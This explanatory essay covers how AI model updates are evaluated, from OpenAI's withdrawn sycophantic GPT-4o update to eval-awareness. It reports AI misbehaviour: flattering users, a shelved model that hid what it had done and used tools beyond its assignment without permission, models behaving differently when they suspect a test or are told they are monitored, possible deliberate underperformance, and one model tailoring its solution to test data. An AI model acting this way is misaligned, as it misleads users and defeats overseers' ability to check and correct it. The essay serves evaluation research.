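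effective votes = votes ÷ (1 + (votes per reviewer − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same reviewer. If ten reviewers cast 29 votes each and ρ is only 0.05, the 290 votes give about as much information as 121 independent votes, so recruiting more reviewers helps more than asking the same ten to vote again.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran most of these checks on an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and still had to withdraw it within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

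OpenAI's update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Offline evaluations generally looked good across areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Users who tried the update seemed to like it.

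OpenAI's expert testers also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update, citing positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

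The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it was not fully independent of the training reward. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one of their measures, and the update had added a reward based on the same clicks. The test could therefore miss hacking of the preference reward.

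Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks, and that this model proved too easy to over-optimise. He also quotes John Schulman, who co-wrote the overoptimisation study with Gao and Hilton. Schulman suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users in an A/B test also judge answers to their own prompts. With the users' consent, a team can have other people judge a sample of the trial conversations and check whether their judgements match the users'.

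A short trial also records only first reactions. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to how satisfied users are over the long term. Asking trial users again after a few weeks would help measure long-term satisfaction, though it delays the release.

### The missing test and the overruled warning

A sycophancy test would probably have caught the problem. In a simple version, the team describes the same quarrel to the model twice, once from each person's side, and counts how often the model tells both people they are right. Suppose the old model does this in 8% of 200 quarrels and the new one in 20%. The 12-point difference has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so even this small test would detect it. The team would have to test the combined update, because testing each change separately could miss an effect that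 appears only when the changes are combined.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI could have based such a test on it. A team with written rules can list the test that covers each one. Any rule without a test needs one, or at least a person who looks for violations.

The decision to release was a separate mistake, because OpenAI already knew that some testers were uneasy. In its defence, the warning was vague, and testers presumably have doubts about good updates too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that 80% of faulty updates and 30% of sound ones make testers uneasy. Then only 23% of the updates that make testers uneasy are faulty, so a company that releases despite their unease will usually release a sound update.

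But a 23% chance of giving hundreds of millions of people a faulty model is high when the alternative is a few days' delay. OpenAI describes the choice as whether to withhold the update despite good results, but it could also have postponed the release while it worked out what the testers had noticed.

Lambert suggests that companies don't do this more often partly because AI researchers are used to improving measured scores and, when many scores look good, can easily assume that those scores cover everything important.

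### What OpenAI promised, and what has happened since

OpenAI announced several changes:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even on qualitative evidence and with good A/B results.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the release process, alongside better offline evaluations, A/B tests and checks against the Model Spec.
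- Some releases would have an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users could give direct feedback first.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

In 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

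Citing a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Jain, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model tried to hide what it had or hadn't done during tasks, and that it used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. It is unclear from these accounts how far the model fell short, or whether an earlier checkpoint would have passed.

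The Astra decision fits the promise to block releases over deception. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would now act on a vague warning, because this time the internal tests had found specific faults. OpenAI would face a harder decision if testers were again uneasy about an update with good scores.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and adversarial audits, in which testers look for bad behaviour. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes alignment testing in the safeguards for using a model internally. Both are OpenAI's own accounts, and outsiders can't easily check how much a tester's doubts affect its decisions.

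An outside review of OpenAI's internal evaluations has begun. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff from this nonprofit research lab would spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, examining how well those evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the work. It decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, presumably including a shelved one like GPT-6.1 Astra.

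### How far to trust hands-on checks

*Olmo 3* made hands-on checks a regular step in choosing checkpoints. For the supervised stage of its Think models, the team trained with several learning rates and picked the best candidates by benchmark score. It then asked each candidate a series of "vibe-test" questions and used the answers to help make the final choice. The final checkpoint was a weighted merge of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates.

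*Olmo 3* reports that in the preference-tuning stage, the team varied the learning rate and the amount of data, shortlisted checkpoints by score, and used the same vibe tests again. Reusing the questions makes impressions from different stages easier to compare. The team also wrote internal questions by hand to judge its data filtering, which removed or reduced irrelevant prompts such as requests to generate images. The team concluded that filtering by topic improved the model's behaviour. The account of these stages doesn't mention a case where the vibe tests overturned the ranking by score, so it is hard to tell how much they added.

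The main objection to such checks, as with the vibe tests of the Instruct models, is that nobody can repeat them. Testers also seem more accurate in hindsight than they were, because people remember the warnings that proved right. People rarely publish accounts of an update that felt slightly off and turned out to be fine.

A person can notice a fault that nobody has written a test for. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of people who build products with language models, found that some use informal checks to decide what to test formally. It also quotes a practitioner who called a verdict "based on vibes" but had reached it by structured scoring in a spreadsheet.

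The objection is convincing when a team uses impressions to rank two nearly equal checkpoints, but much less so when an impression only triggers a closer look, because a false alarm then wastes little time. Three practices make such impressions more reliable.

The first is to record the example behind each impression. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people try out models, collected cases from YouTube and Reddit in which someone judged a model on a specific task, and excluded general opinions. For each case it recorded the task, the models, a direct quotation and the words that expressed the judgment. A tester's log can use similar fields, with the prompt and answer in place of the quotation, so that a colleague can repeat the test.

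If a tester finds the new model slightly off, a blind comparison can check whether the impression is real. The tester reads 20 pairs of answers, one from each model, in random order and without labels. For each pair, the tester picks the answer that feels off. A tester who was only guessing would pick the new model 16 or more times in about 1 of every 170 such tests. OpenAI's testers could have done this in an afternoon, before anyone could describe the fault precisely. The method works less well if the new model has an obvious but harmless habit that gives it away.

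Written criteria then turn the impression into a measurement. If testers say that the new model is "too agreeable", the team can define this as endorsing a plan without mentioning an obvious risk. Two people apply the definition separately to the same answers, and Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each mark 30% of answers as too agreeable, and their judgments match on 82% of all answers. Chance alone would give 58% agreement (0.3² + 0.7²), so κ is 0.24 ÷ 0.42, or 0.57. This is moderate agreement, and a clearer definition of "too agreeable" would probably raise it.

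*VibeCheck* (2024), a method that finds such criteria automatically, tests each criterion for this kind of agreement and also measures how well it predicts which model wrote an answer and which answer people prefer. The last two tests are useful together before a release. If the new model is clearly more agreeable than the old one and people prefer more agreeable answers, users will vote in favor of the fault, and a higher win rate won't be good evidence that the model has improved.

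### Models that recognise a test

All behaviour tests rely on the model acting in the test as it would in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in the institute's pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result, but very few cases measured its behaviour when it showed no suspicion.

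Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. peralice took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a few days' work on one task, chosen because the line seemed most likely to have an effect there, and peralice calls them very tentative.

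Telling a model that it is being monitored may also affect its written reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told this, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI tests.

The error can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated didn't significantly change its scores. Telling it what the evaluation supposedly measured moved them substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. This may explain peralice's result, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

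For a held-out behaviour score, recognition acts as a bias that more prompts can't remove. If a model recognises a share r of the tests,

measured fault rate = r × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − r) × rate when it doesn't

If the two rates are 7% and 34% and r is 0.96, the measured rate is about 8%. Using 10,000 prompts would make that figure more precise without removing the bias. The bias can also distort comparisons between checkpoints. If r rises from 0.2 to 0.9 during a run while the two underlying rates stay the same, the measured rate falls from 29% to 10%. A selection rule would then favour the later checkpoint, although it behaves no better in use.

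A team can look for this by running the same prompts with and without a line like peralice's. A large difference means the score depends on how the model interprets the situation. Finding no difference doesn't rule the problem out, because the model may have recognised the test without the line. Comparing test results with results from real use gives better evidence, and Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track the difference directly. Before a release, the small trial with users is the closest equivalent, provided someone checks the conversations for faults instead of counting approvals.

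Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters less when a verifier checks its answers. A model that realises it is taking a maths test still has to find the right answer, so a correct answer is good evidence of ability. It could still do badly on purpose, which would make its score too low.

The protection that a verifiable score offers depends on the verifier. On a programming task with known flaws in its scoring, Fable 5.2 did much of its work outside the part the scorer measured and tailored its solution to the test data. The final check of a verifiable score therefore needs its own test program, as hidden tests do.
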